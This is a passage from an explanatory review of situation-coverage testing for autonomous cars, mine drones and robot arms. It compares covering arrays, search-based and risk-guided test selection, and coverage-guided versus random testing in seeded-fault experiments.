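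*The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, a larger study by Gay, Staats and colleagues, compared tests generated to satisfy three common code coverage criteria with random tests on seven systems, including cockpit displays and parts of a medical pump. On four systems, the generated tests found up to 40.6% fewer faults than the same number of random tests. On the other three, they did as well or better. Coverage worked better as a supplement to random testing. When the researchers generated random tests first and then kept a subset with the same coverage, the subset sometimes found up to 13.1% more faults than an equal number of purely random tests. These results are for code coverage and may not apply to situation coverage, but they support using situation coverage to check a varied set of tests rather than as the only target.

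The other warning, from Alexander and colleagues, is that it is "quite unclear" how much confidence a score below 100% should give. If tests fill 57 of the 60 cells, coverage is 95%. The gap may not matter much if the three empty cells are for cars at dead ends. It probably matters more if they are for a lorry, a bicycle and a pedestrian at the crossroads, because the car under test has then met only other cars at the busiest type of junction. The percentage is the same in both cases, so a developer should publish the list of empty cells along with it. European aviation guidelines avoid the problem by requiring complete coverage of the operational design domain, as Stefani and colleagues note, though what counts as complete still depends on how the developer defined the cells.

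In reply to these doubts, Alexander and colleagues argue that developers can't avoid making a claim about coverage, because anyone who says a robot has had enough testing is already claiming that it has been through an adequate range of situations. If the developer lists and counts those situations, other people can at least examine the claim. Alexander and colleagues don't suggest relying on situation coverage alone. Their argument is a good reason to measure it, but doesn't establish how high the score should be or which cells to define.

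## How is a situation space too large to test cut down?

Suppose the courier's developer chooses ten factors, such as rainfall, daylight and road surface, and gives each three levels. The situation space then has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cells. A team running one track test every ten minutes, day and night, would need more than a year to test each cell once, and an eleventh factor would triple the time. The developer can therefore test only a small part of the space, and every way of choosing that part depends on an assumption about where the failures are.

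### Covering every pair

A team that can't test every combination of ten factors, each with three possible values, may still be able to test every pair of values, such as heavy rain with darkness. Ten factors make 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of values, for a total of 405. Each test sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 of these combinations. Nine tests would be enough if no combination appeared twice, but with ten factors some must repeat. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 14 as the smallest number of tests that works. Five three-valued factors need 11 tests and eight need 13, so adding factors requires few extra tests.

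A set of tests that covers every pair in this way is a covering array. The York drone's grid of five yes-or-no questions is small enough to show one in full. The grid has 32 cells, and these six flights cover every pair of answers:

| Flight | Corner | Obstacle | Near a wall | Dark | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
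| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

For example, flight 5 combines darkness with an obstacle, and flight 2 combines darkness with a clear path. Kokkala and colleagues give a formula for two-level factors, by which six flights are the minimum here and would still be enough for ten questions. But no flight combines a corner, an obstacle and darkness, so a drone that crashed only when all three occurred together would pass all six.

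Testers can guard against this by covering every combination of three factors, or four, or more. In general, t-way testing covers every combination of values for every group of t factors. For the courier's ten factors, the numbers are:

| Factors taken together (t) | Combinations of values | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 405 | 14 |
| 3 | 3,240 | at least 27 |
| 4 | 17,010 | at least 81 |
| 6 | 153,090 | at least 729 |

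The last three minimums come from arithmetic. For instance, any three factors have 3³ = 27 combinations of levels, and each test covers only one of them, so covering them all takes at least 27 tests. Real arrays usually need more tests than the minimum. The 14 tests that cover every pair can include at most 14 × 120 = 1,680 of the 3,240 triples, or about half.

Some combinations can't occur, and testers have to account for these constraints before they build the array. Suppose the mine bars people from unlit tunnels, which rules out flights 2 and 6. Deleting those two rows would also remove the only flight that turns a corner on a clear path and the only one with both a person and a waypoint near a wall. The program that generates the array needs the rule as an input so that it can cover those pairs in other flights. However, somebody may walk into the dark tunnel despite the rule, and ESHA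 is supposed to find encounters like that. Developers should therefore use constraints only to exclude what is physically impossible, such as a crossroads on a road with no junctions.

### Do failures involve only a few factors?

Covering pairs or triples makes sense only if failures seldom depend on more factors than that. The main evidence comes from researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, who examined software failures between 1999 and 2004 and counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each one. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes a fault that appears only when an altitude is 0 and a volume is below 2.2. In a web server, according to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single condition caused about 40% of failures, pairs caused another 30%, and three or fewer conditions accounted for almost 90%. NIST (2016) knew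 of no failure that had needed more than six conditions.

NIST therefore describes testing of all 4-way to 6-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but warns that it isn't guaranteed to find every defect. The evidence consists mostly of failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed, which creates a bias that is hard to remove. A failure that needed eight conditions at once would be rare and difficult to explain, so it would be less likely to be recorded. Kuhn, one of the NIST researchers, called the results of six early studies "certainly not conclusive". One of the six used seeded faults instead of natural ones.

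The number of factors in a failure also depends on how the developer defines them. The self-driving car misjudged a turning lorry only when the vehicles took certain paths. If the developer records the points where each vehicle enters and leaves the junction as separate factors, the failure involves those four factors and the type of vehicle, making five. If the developer combines the two paths into a single factor, as SitCov does with its 12 encounters, the failure involves only two factors, and tests that cover every pair will include it.

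A more basic doubt is that a fault in a learned component may depend on many variables at once. The altitude fault comes from a condition that a programmer wrote with two variables in it, but a neural network has no such conditions, and many small effects can add up. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian when its confidence is at least 0.5, its confidence in perfect conditions is 0.9, and each of ten mild problems, such as light rain or a slightly scratched lens, reduces that by 0.1. With any four problems, the confidence is 0.5 and the detector still reports the pedestrian, but a fifth makes it miss. The tests in a covering array normally include several problems at once, so one may happen to include five, but a pairwise or 4-way array doesn't guarantee it.

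Real detectors are unlikely to be this tidy, and researchers disagree about how useful combinatorial testing is for them. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) argues that it can handle large input spaces and reveal problems that appear only when parts of a system interact. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) notes that other researchers have criticised its use in deep learning. According to *TestifAI* (2026), existing methods use it to generate varied inputs and do not predict how combined problems affect a model's behaviour. Nobody appears to have counted how many conditions it takes to make learned detectors fail, as NIST did for ordinary software. Until someone does, developers can use covering arrays to spread their tests, but they can't use NIST's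 figures to argue that the tests have found nearly every fault.

Car developers often use a covering array as the first of several steps. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a method in which the array selects a range for each factor and random sampling then picks exact values within those ranges. The sampling is often weighted by how common each value is on real roads. A clustering program then groups similar hazardous scenarios, and testers run only the centre of each group. This saves many runs, but the centre is an average and can be less dangerous than some members of the group. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead in some scenarios and 30 metres ahead in others, the centre is about 20 metres, where the car may be able to stop even if it would hit the pedestrian at 10.

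### Searching for failures

The tests in a covering array are all chosen before any are run, whereas a search program uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. In their 2020 review of coverage-based testing, Tahir and Alexander found that 10 of the 26 studies used some form of search and 12 used random generation.

Lesage and Alexander (2021), in *SASSI*, compared the two on a robot arm that works alongside a person in a factory. The worker places metal parts on a bench, and the arm carries them to a spot welder and back. In the real factory, a cage keeps the worker away from the moving arm, but the simulation has only a sensor that stops the arm when someone enters its area. The researchers used STPA to identify three hazards to monitor: the arm exceeds the speed limit for its area, it moves too fast near something, or it is involved in a collision. They also monitored two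 unsafe actions, moving while the area is obstructed and stopping short of the target. Between runs, they varied the arm's starting position, the worker's position, and whether a speed restriction was on.

A search needs to know which of two harmless runs came closer to an accident. Lesage and Alexander therefore score each condition from 0 (false) to 1 (true), with values in between for near misses. For the hazard of moving too fast near something, the score of a run is

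max over time of min(near, fast).

If the arm is over its speed limit, "fast" is 1. If a person is halfway into the margin around the danger distance, "near" is 0.5, and the hazard scores 0.5 at that moment. Each hazard's score for the run is its highest score at any moment. The program multiplies each of these scores by 10 and adds the scores of the unsafe actions, so the worst possible run scores 3 × 10 + 2 = 32.

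Six strategies each had 1,000 runs. One chose situations at random. Two used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best situations so far and varies them, to find either the highest or the lowest scores. The other three were versions of a quality-diversity search, which keeps the best example of each type of outcome so the results stay varied.

Random choice did as well as the searches. All six strategies triggered all three hazards and both unsafe actions, and found the same number of outcome types. This is probably because the simulated workplace was so dangerous that almost any run went wrong, so searching gave little advantage. Lesage and Alexander say that a safer system would provide a better comparison. Search may still be useful, but a developer would need to try both to know whether it beats random testing.

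The runs were more useful for checking the safety analysis. In some of them, the worker walked into a stationary arm. The STPA analysis had not linked this collision to any unsafe action because nothing in the model controlled the worker. The quality-diversity search also let the researchers review examples of six outcome types instead of 1,000 runs. From these examples, they noticed that the arm could reach outside its area and hit someone there.

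The experiment's run times also indicate when a developer needs to cut down the space. A batch of 1,000 runs took about five hours on a laptop, or 18 seconds per run. At that speed, the laptop could test one example from each of the courier's 59,049 cells in about 12 days. SitCov's 20 million combinations would take more than 11 years, and a simulator with realistic camera images would probably be slower.

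### Does a search show that testing was thorough?

A list of failures helps engineers fix them, but it is a poor measure of how much of the space a search has explored. A search might use 900 of its 1,000 runs on small variations of one collision. If a search finds no failures, the system may be safe, or the search may have become stuck among harmless situations.

Lesage and Alexander measure coverage separately from the search. They divide each hazard into its conditions, such as "the arm is too fast" and "something is near", and check whether the tests have made each condition both true and false, and whether each pair of conditions has occurred in all four combinations. Testers can calculate this coverage regardless of how they chose the tests. All six strategies covered 75% of the single conditions and between 54.1% and 55.0% of the two-condition combinations.

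This answers only part of the objection. Some of the missing combinations are impossible, because the worker cannot be at the bench and the welder at the same time. The researchers still counted these in the total, so a score of 55% might be close to the highest possible or far below it. The conditions also come from the safety analysis, so this measure can't reveal a hazard that the analysis missed.

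Another approach is to map where the system passes as well as where it fails. Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose GUARD, a method that uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts results at untested values from results at nearby ones and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. GUARD uses these predictions to divide the space at a chosen probability instead of into fixed bands. It outperformed existing approaches in their evaluation, for which they introduced new measures. The map covers the whole chosen space, but it relies on nearby values giving similar results, so it could miss a narrow dangerous region between two tests that the vehicle passes, such as one angle of low sun that blinds the camera.

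### Scoring situations by expected risk

Developers usually have some idea of which situations are dangerous before they run any tests. *Fuzzifying the Operational Design Domain* (Proma, Bin Firoz, Paterson et al., 2026) presents a way to select tests for drones in mines using these opinions.

Their method uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. If an ordinary grid defines a tunnel under 2 metres wide as narrow, a tunnel of 1.99 metres is narrow and one of 2.01 metres is not, though the difference would hardly affect a drone. In fuzzy logic, both tunnels can be narrow to a degree of about 0.5. Experts then write rules in words, such as one that assigns a high risk to very low light in a narrow tunnel. In a common form of fuzzy logic, a rule applies as strongly as its weakest condition. If the tunnel is narrow to a degree of 0.6 and the light is very low to a degree of 0.9,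 this rule applies with a strength of 0.6. The program combines all the rules into a single risk score for the situation.

Proma later tried a version of this method against seeded faults, and it did better than random selection. In that version, the drone flies only in situations that score above 0.7. The score expresses relative risk, so 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of a crash. The program scores a situation before anybody has tested it, whereas the score in SASSI depends on what happened during a run.

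Proma and colleagues report that the gradual scale rates many situations as medium risk that a method with sharp boundaries rates as high risk, and that it still covers the hazardous situations. Fewer high-risk situations mean fewer flights, but this is safe only if the rules put the right situations in the high-risk group.

If a rule underrates the danger of a situation, the tests will probably not reveal the mistake. Suppose the experts assume that a wide, well-lit tunnel is safe, but its smooth walls give the drone's depth camera too little texture to measure distance. The situation scores 0.3, the drone never flies there, and the developer sees no evidence against the rule. Overrating the danger does less harm, because the team wastes a few flights and finds out. If the experts who write the rules also designed the drone, they may overlook the same hazards in the rules as they did in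 the design.

A developer can limit this risk by reserving some flights for randomly chosen low-scoring situations. If the drone completes 300 of these without a violation, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate across the situations that the rules would have excluded. This bound is weak for a safety-critical machine, but there would be no bound without those flights. Dangerous situations are still over-represented in the full set of tests, so an estimate of the overall failure rate has to correct for that, as importance sampling does.

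### Counting what the system meets

The approaches described so far start with factors that people have chosen. Some researchers instead use the vehicle's sensor data to count how many different surroundings it has encountered.

*PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) bases its coverage measure on the space a vehicle could physically reach. It first uses the vehicle's speed and steering to work out where the vehicle could go in the next few moments. It ignores anything the sensors have detected outside that area, because this is less likely to affect what the vehicle does, and reduces what is left to a simple geometric outline. Moments with the same outline count as one situation, and each new outline raises the coverage.

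Speed affects which situations count as different. In two seconds, a car at 5 metres per second covers 10 metres, and one at 30 metres per second covers 60, so only the faster car could reach a parked van 40 metres ahead in that time. A hand-made grid with an entry for "parked vehicle ahead" would treat the two cases as the same unless it also included speed.

In a study of two vehicles in two simulators, coverage had a high positive correlation with the number of crashes the tests found. However, both numbers tend to rise as testers add more runs, so a correlation is most informative about a measure when the test sets are the same size. Neelofar and Aleti (2023), in *Towards Reliable AI*, also report a strong correlation between their measures of test quality and the number of bugs found in simulation. Their method places the tests on a two-dimensional map so that testers can see which areas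 are empty.

The geometric outline omits surface conditions and object types. Snow-covered grass has much the same shape as bare grass, and a child may have the same outline as a litter bin. The measure could therefore count the courier's slide towards the children as a repeat of an ordinary stop.

*S3C* (2024), by Elbaum and other colleagues, addresses part of this problem by recording what the objects are and how they are arranged. Their program turns each camera image into a scene graph, in which the nodes are objects and the edges are the spatial relationships between them (*Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, 2026). A graph might record that a van is close ahead in the car's own lane and that a pedestrian is to its right. Testers can then count the different graphs in a set of images, or check whether the set includes the arrangements that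 a written test specification requires.

In simulation, *S3C* separated the types of input that caused failures better than existing techniques did. A useful measure should put scenes that make a car fail in different cells from scenes that do not, and this result is direct evidence that the graphs do so more often. The result is relevant to the uniformity hypothesis, which the hand-made grids mostly assume. Trials on public datasets showed both potential and shortcomings.

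With real images, a learned component has to identify the objects first, and it may make the same mistakes as the vehicle. If both classify a guide dog as a bag, the graph contains a bag and the encounter with the dog is not counted. A graph that contains only objects and positions would also not distinguish a van in sunshine from a van in fog.

*SCOUT* (2025) objects that measures such as PhysCov and GUARD often depend on a particular simulator or an explicit model of the environment, which makes them hard to use elsewhere. A developer using these measures also still needs a list of possible scenes. Without one, the developer can report that its tests produced 5,000 different scenes, but not what share of the possible scenes that is.

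### Generating the missing scenes

Developers who know which situations their tests lack still have to create them. Writing each one by hand is slow, and waiting for it to happen on the road may take years. Developers have started to use generative models, which learn from recorded examples and produce new ones on request. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows how the driverless vehicle company Nuro does this, and includes a synthetic scene that a program generated from a plain-language description to fill a gap in coverage.

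A generator reduces the effort of testing more than it changes which situations are tested. If a covering array requires a cyclist in heavy rain at an unlit roundabout, a tester can ask the generator for that situation. The generator can also produce many versions of it, which helps where one run per cell is too few.

The tester has to check that a generated scene matches the request before marking the cell as covered. Suppose the courier's developer asks for snow on a grass verge. The model might produce a convincing picture of snow while the simulator still gives the wheels the grip of dry grass. The scene could then fairly test whether the camera recognises snow, but the robot would stop safely in the simulator and slide on the real verge. Generators also depend on their training data, which has the fewest examples of the rare situations that testers most need.

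*SCOUT* describes other recent research that uses language models to estimate coverage. This could save people from having to label every generated scene. But if one model generates a scene and a similar model assigns it to a cell, both may make the same mistake. Having people check a sample would show how often this happens.

A developer can combine several of these methods, for example by using a covering array for the whole space and then searching near any failures.

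| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-way covering array | Every possible combination of values for any t factors is in at least one test | Failures depend on t factors or fewer, and one test can represent a level | Larger interactions; factors nobody listed |
| Search for failures | Nothing in advance | The score rises as a run comes closer to an accident | Failures unlike those it is following; any measure of thoroughness |
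| Gaussian process map | An estimate for every point in the chosen space, with its uncertainty | Nearby values give similar results | Small, isolated dangerous regions |
| Fuzzy risk scores | Every selected test is one that the expert rules rate as high risk | The rules are right | Dangerous situations with low scores |
| Reachable geometry | A count of the different physical surroundings met | Shape and distance determine behaviour | Grip, colour, weather and types of object |
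| Scene graphs | A count of the different arrangements of objects met | The labels are correct and the graph includes the relations that matter | Anything outside the graph's vocabulary |
| Learned scene generation | No particular level of coverage | The scene matches the request and is realistic enough for the test | Situations nobody asks for |

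## Does testing for situation coverage find more faults?

Developers measure situation coverage because they expect tests that cover more situations to find more faults. Researchers can check this by seeding faults in the software and counting how many each testing method finds. Companies need the answer. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports interviews with people who test automated driving systems at several companies, none of whom described an established way to decide when scenario coverage is sufficient.

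### A simulated car with seven faults

*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) compared coverage-guided and random tests on a simple simulated car. The car had to find a target on a map of roads, T-junctions and dead ends without hitting parked or moving cars, leaving the road, or unnecessarily crossing the centre line.

Three distances defined the cells: from the car's starting point to the target, from the target to the previous junction, and from the target to the nearest obstacle. Each distance had six levels, which gave 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells. Hawkins and Alexander admit that they chose these distances mostly because they were easy to implement, and that very different maps can fall in the same cell.

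The coverage-guided program generated 20,000 random maps, ran a map only if its cell was still empty, and discarded the rest. The random program ran every map it generated, for the same amount of computing time. Both ran each map seven times, with a different seeded fault each time. One fault halved the range at which the car could see road markings. Another made it look for obstacles only straight ahead while overtaking. These are the averages over five repetitions:

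| Result | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps run | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells filled | about 80% | 36% |
| Seeded faults found by all the maps together | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |

Coverage-guided testing more than doubled coverage, but both it and random testing found every fault. The coverage-guided maps detected slightly more faults on average, but they took longer to run, so random testing ran more maps in the same computing time. Multiplying the number of maps by the faults per map gives about 860 detections for coverage-guided testing and 980 for random testing.

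More than half of the difference per map came from two faults that affect only overtaking. Hawkins and Alexander explain that a car is more likely to overtake on a long journey, and the coverage criterion required some long journeys. A tester could probably get much of the same benefit by setting a random generator to produce longer routes.

The car also had at least one accident in about a third of runs with no seeded fault. The program recorded a seeded fault as found if the faulty code had run and the car had any accident, whatever the cause. Even if all seven faults were harmless, the program could have recorded about 7 × ⅓ ≈ 2.3 of them as found on each map. Longer journeys may also allow more time for such accidents, which could explain part of the coverage-guided tests' advantage.

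Hawkins and Alexander prepared 20 faults but used only the seven that were easy enough to detect above this background. Random testing was already good at finding those seven, so the comparison was less informative.

A further experiment used different numbers of candidate maps to produce test sets with between 38% and 68% coverage. Coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in the share of runs that found a fault (r² = 0.1681). However, the share of runs is an odd measure to compare with coverage, because a tester who fills new cells hopes to find different faults and does not need each run to be more likely to crash.

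### When coverage should help

Easy faults can't show which of the two methods finds more faults, because both are almost certain to find them. Suppose a fault causes an accident on 10% of maps in every cell. The chance of seeing no accident on any of 170 maps is 0.9¹⁷⁰, or about two in a hundred million, regardless of how the tester chose them.

Situation coverage should be most useful for finding a fault that causes an accident on every map in one cell and has no effect anywhere else. The tests find such a fault if they fill that cell. If the fault is equally likely to be in any of the 216 cells, the chance of finding it equals the coverage, which was 80% for the guided tests and 36% for the random ones.

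Random testing can have the advantage when a fault affects only part of a cell. Suppose the fault causes an accident on one in ten maps in a cell that the random generator produces often. The coverage-guided program runs one map in that cell and has a 10% chance of finding the fault. If the random program runs 20 maps there, it has an 88% chance.

Software researchers have long known about this trade-off. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares scenario-based testing to partition testing, in which testers divide the possible inputs into groups and try at least one from each. Partition testing saves effort if failures cluster in certain groups. Zhao and colleagues conclude that whether partition testing or random testing is better depends on where the failures are.

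### Two experiments at a T-junction

Tahir and Alexander made the next comparison in 2021 with SitCov, their generator that favours the least-used conditions. They seeded three faults in the way the self-driving car detected other vehicles. The first made the car ignore any vehicle that its neural network detected with less than 95% confidence. The second made it react only to vehicles near the centre of the camera image, and the third made it brake only when a vehicle was extremely close. They ran 100 tests with each fault and compared the results with those from the same 100 situations without the fault.

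| Seeded fault | Failures in 100 random runs | Failures in 100 SitCov runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Confidence threshold too high | 69 | 58 |
| Vehicle must be near the centre | 54 | 51 |
| Vehicle must be very close | 40 | 37 |

Subtracting the 30 failures that occurred without a fault leaves 39, 24 and 10 failures for random testing, and 28, 21 and 7 for SitCov. Random testing triggered each fault more often, but the differences are small. Even the largest, 69 failures against 58 before the subtraction, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the methods were equally good. Tahir and Alexander describe the two methods as more or less the same at revealing faults.

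The experiment had little chance of showing a benefit from coverage. SitCov counts encounters and conditions separately. If a random generator gives each of the 12 encounters the same chance, 100 runs are about 99.8% likely to include them all, and almost certain to include every level of every condition. Random testing therefore covered nearly everything that SitCov counts. Over many batches, both methods would also use each level equally often, which gives no strong reason to expect one to cause more crashes. A difference might appear if SitCov tracked combinations of conditions, because 100 random runs would miss most of them.

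In *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, Proma and Alexander (2023) suspected that the faults had been too easy to find. They repeated the experiment with subtler versions of them and predicted that SitCov would now do better.

| Setting | Normal value | 2021 fault | 2023 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence needed to detect a vehicle | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
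| Part of the image in which a vehicle counts | 0.02–0.98 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Distance threshold for braking | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Random generation again did better than SitCov overall, although the two were comparable for the fault involving the centre of the image. With the braking fault, SitCov recorded 27 failures, fewer than with no fault. Proma and Alexander suggest that the car's simple software and single camera may explain this.

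Chance is another possible explanation. If a car fails in 30% of its runs, the number of failures in a batch of 100 will typically be four or five above or below 30. Repeating the same starting conditions doesn't remove all of this variation, because CARLA, the simulator in both studies, can produce different results from the same start (Shin, 2026, *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*). Proma and Alexander had made the faults subtler without making the car more reliable, so the extra failures were harder to distinguish from the ones it already had.

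Alexander helped propose situation coverage and took part in all three studies, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain the results. However, the 2021 and 2023 experiments used the same generator and much the same car, so they should not count as two independent failures of the idea.

### A drone in high-risk situations

In 2026, Proma reported a York experiment in which guided testing won clearly. It used five mutants, or deliberately altered versions, of the software that controls the mine drone. Each mutant flew ten times in random situations and ten times in situations that expert rules had scored above 0.7 for risk. This table shows how many flights detected, or "killed", each mutant:

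| What the mutant changes | Random situations | High-risk situations |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| A control threshold | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| A stored state | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| A logical condition | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Arithmetic and a stored state | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Total | 12 of 50 (24%) | 48 of 50 (96%) |

The totals match the scores that Proma gives, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. But those scores are the share of flights that killed a mutant, whereas researchers more often report the share of mutants that at least one test killed. By that measure, random testing scored 80% (four of five mutants) and high-risk testing scored 100%. The high-risk flights found faults faster and more consistently, but ten random flights were enough to find all but one.

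The experiment provides evidence about choosing tests by risk, but little about coverage. Neither method was designed to fill empty cells, and Proma does not report how many cells each one filled. The high-risk flights may well have covered less of the situation space, since they excluded everything with a lower score. The result supports searching for difficult situations instead of varied ones, an alternative that Alexander and colleagues considered in 2015.

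A more serious problem with the comparison is that Proma does not define a kill and reports no flights of the unaltered controller in the high-risk situations. A test kills a mutant only if the mutant behaves differently from the original program. For driving software, Shin proposes calling a mutant weakly killed if it changes the steering or throttle without affecting safety, and strongly killed if it breaks a safety rule that the original obeyed in the same situation.

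Those flights matter because the rules assign high risk to dark, narrow tunnels, and an earlier version of the drone had crashed in total darkness with no seeded fault. If the unaltered controller also crashes in nine out of ten high-risk situations, a score of 96% reveals almost nothing about the mutants. All five mutants scored nine or ten in those situations, although their faults were quite different. This could mean that the rules are very good at finding situations that expose faults, or that the drone would crash there even without a seeded fault.

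The random flights provide a partial check on the drone's background failure rate. One mutant survived all ten, so the rate in random situations is probably below 26%, unless that mutant's fault prevented crashes. There is no similar check for the high-risk situations. Flying the unaltered controller in each of them would take few extra flights and would show how many of the 48 kills were due to the mutants.

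### Comparisons by other researchers

In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of choosing 100 test runs from a larger pool. Their first pool contained 1,219 events from a driving simulator. They judged 230 to be genuine failures of the driving system and 690 to be artefacts (simulation errors), such as an emergency stop where the map has a disconnected road. They built a second pool to imitate the mixed output of a generative simulator.

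| How they chose 100 runs | Genuine failures, first pool | Artefacts, first pool | Genuine failures, second pool | Artefacts, second pool | Kinds of failure, second pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 15 | 55 | 71 | 7 | 5 |
| For coverage only | 17 | 58 | 47 | 2 | 6 |
| For risk only | 100 | 0 | 61 | 25 | 6 |

In the first pool, choosing for coverage was no better than chance. A random choice of 100 events would include about 19 genuine failures on average, so neither 15 nor 17 is remarkable. In the second pool, choosing for coverage found fewer failures than random choice but one more kind of failure. Finding more kinds of failure is closer to what a tester wants from coverage, since repeating a known failure adds little.

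However, the kind of failure was one of the features that counted towards coverage, so including a new kind raised the method's score. Cui and colleagues also chose from runs that had already finished. A tester choosing what to run next doesn't know which runs will fail, so the perfect score for risk in the first pool is less impressive than it looks. When they combined coverage with risk, realism and a penalty for artefacts, they selected 99 genuine failures from the first pool and kept nearly all of the coverage. This suggests that testers may not have to choose between coverage and risk, although the combined method also selected from finished runs.

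Neelofar and Aleti found a strong correlation between the number of failures and the area that failing tests occupy on their map, but testers can calculate that area only after they have found the failures. The correlation between coverage and the number of failures was moderate and not statistically significant, in tests of both Baidu's Apollo driving software and a lane-keeping system. One common measure of diversity rose as the number of failures rose in Apollo, but fell as failures rose in the lane-keeping system.

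All the test sets in that study had 2,500 scenarios, so differences in size did not distort the results. But Neelofar and Aleti decided in advance what share of each set would be failures, from 5% to 75%. Their experiment can therefore show whether a measure differs between sets with few and many failures, but not what happens when a tester tries to raise coverage.

Other studies had more favourable results. Hildebrandt and colleagues found a high correlation between crashes and their measure of where a vehicle could physically go. Sheikhi (2022) describes a program that tests racing-car software by repeatedly altering earlier inputs, using coverage to choose which ones to alter. It produced crashes at more positions around the track than three other programs did. Both measures depend on what the vehicle does during a run, whereas the York experiments with cars classified each situation before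 the run began. Scoring coverage during the run may therefore work better, but this is only a guess because there are so few studies and they differ in many other ways.

Variety alone doesn't guarantee an advantage over random testing. Sorokin (2024) studied how well a search program covered the inputs that make a system fail, and random testing covered them better. Rewarding the program for variety roughly halved the gap, but random testing still did at least as well.

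### Were the systems too immature?

Hawkins and Alexander expected coverage-guided testing to work better on mature, complex systems. The earlier calculation supports this in principle. As developers fix the faults that cause frequent crashes, more of the remaining faults should depend on unusual combinations of conditions, which random tests may miss. A similar explanation applies to Lesage and Alexander's robot arm experiment, in which random choice did as well as the searches.

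The 2023 experiment did not test this explanation, because it changed the faults but used the same unreliable car. Researchers also need to say beforehand how reliable a system has to be. Almost any complex system has some unexplained failures, so without that threshold they can blame immaturity for every disappointing result.

Suitable systems may be hard to find outside companies. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports major defects in four open driving systems: Apollo, Autoware, and the autopilots of the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. The tests put each vehicle in a critical situation that it could still have handled safely. These systems may have improved since, and commercial driverless taxis are probably more reliable, but the taxis' software is private. A company could run the comparison on old versions of its software, using faults it has since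 fixed.

Even in a more mature system, testing for situation coverage might not find more faults. The last faults may each affect a tiny part of one cell, and one test per cell would usually miss them. Full coverage of a program's code leaves similar gaps. In *Mutation Testing of Simulink Cyber-Physical System Models* (2026), tests that exercised every decision and condition in one control model failed to detect 16 of its 89 mutants. In another model, the best single test detected 40.1% of the mutants, and adding the other 20 tests raised the total to only 41.0%.

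Code coverage is not an obvious replacement for situation coverage either. *DriveFuzz* (2022) tested Autoware for six hours. Code coverage soon levelled off at about 32%, and much of the unused code was unrelated to driving, but the vehicle kept showing new behaviour, including collisions and speeding.

### An experiment that could decide the question

A fair test needs a system that rarely fails when no fault has been seeded, perhaps in fewer than one run in a hundred. Researchers should set this limit in advance and measure the failure rate across the whole situation space, including the situations they expect to be dangerous.

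The faults should come from the system's own repair history where possible. Shin notes that tests that catch simple mutants of ordinary software tend to catch complex real faults too, but nobody has established whether this holds for driving systems. Shin also suggests altering the messages between parts of the system, for example by deleting a vehicle from the detector's output for one second, to imitate accidents that arise from how the parts interact. The people who define the cells should not know the faults, or they might draw the boundaries to fit them.

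Researchers could then compare four methods with equal computing time: random testing, risk-guided testing, coverage-guided testing with the developer's cells, and coverage-guided testing with the same number of arbitrary cells. The last method is a control, because if arbitrary cells work just as well, the benefit comes from spreading the tests out and not from the hazard analysis behind the developer's cells.

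To count as detecting a fault, a test should cause a safety violation in the altered system that the unaltered system avoids in the same situation. Because simulator results can vary between runs, researchers should run both versions several times and compare how often each fails. They should also exclude artefacts and count distinct faults rather than crashes. In *Dynasto* (2026), about 200 apparently unique failures of each driving system followed only about 12 patterns.

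The York experiments used seven, three, three and five faults, which is too few to detect a modest advantage. If random testing finds half of the faults and coverage-guided testing finds 65%, researchers would need to test each method on about 170 faults to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. They would need fewer if they tested both methods on the same faults.

This experiment would be large but feasible. Trying 170 faults in 200 situations with four methods would take 136,000 runs. SitCov took about a minute and a half per run on a desktop computer in 2021, so 20 such computers would finish in about a week, or three weeks if they did each run three times.

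If the immaturity explanation is right, coverage-guided testing should have its largest advantage over random testing with faults that affect only a few cells, and little or none with faults that affect many. If coverage-guided testing does no better on the faults that affect only a few cells, in a system that meets the agreed limit, the explanation is wrong.

Researchers should also record how often each fault would cause a failure in real use, because finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of those may prevent fewer failures than fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years. Coverage-guided tests are likely to find more of the faults that rarely cause failures, because they test rare situations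 as much as common ones.

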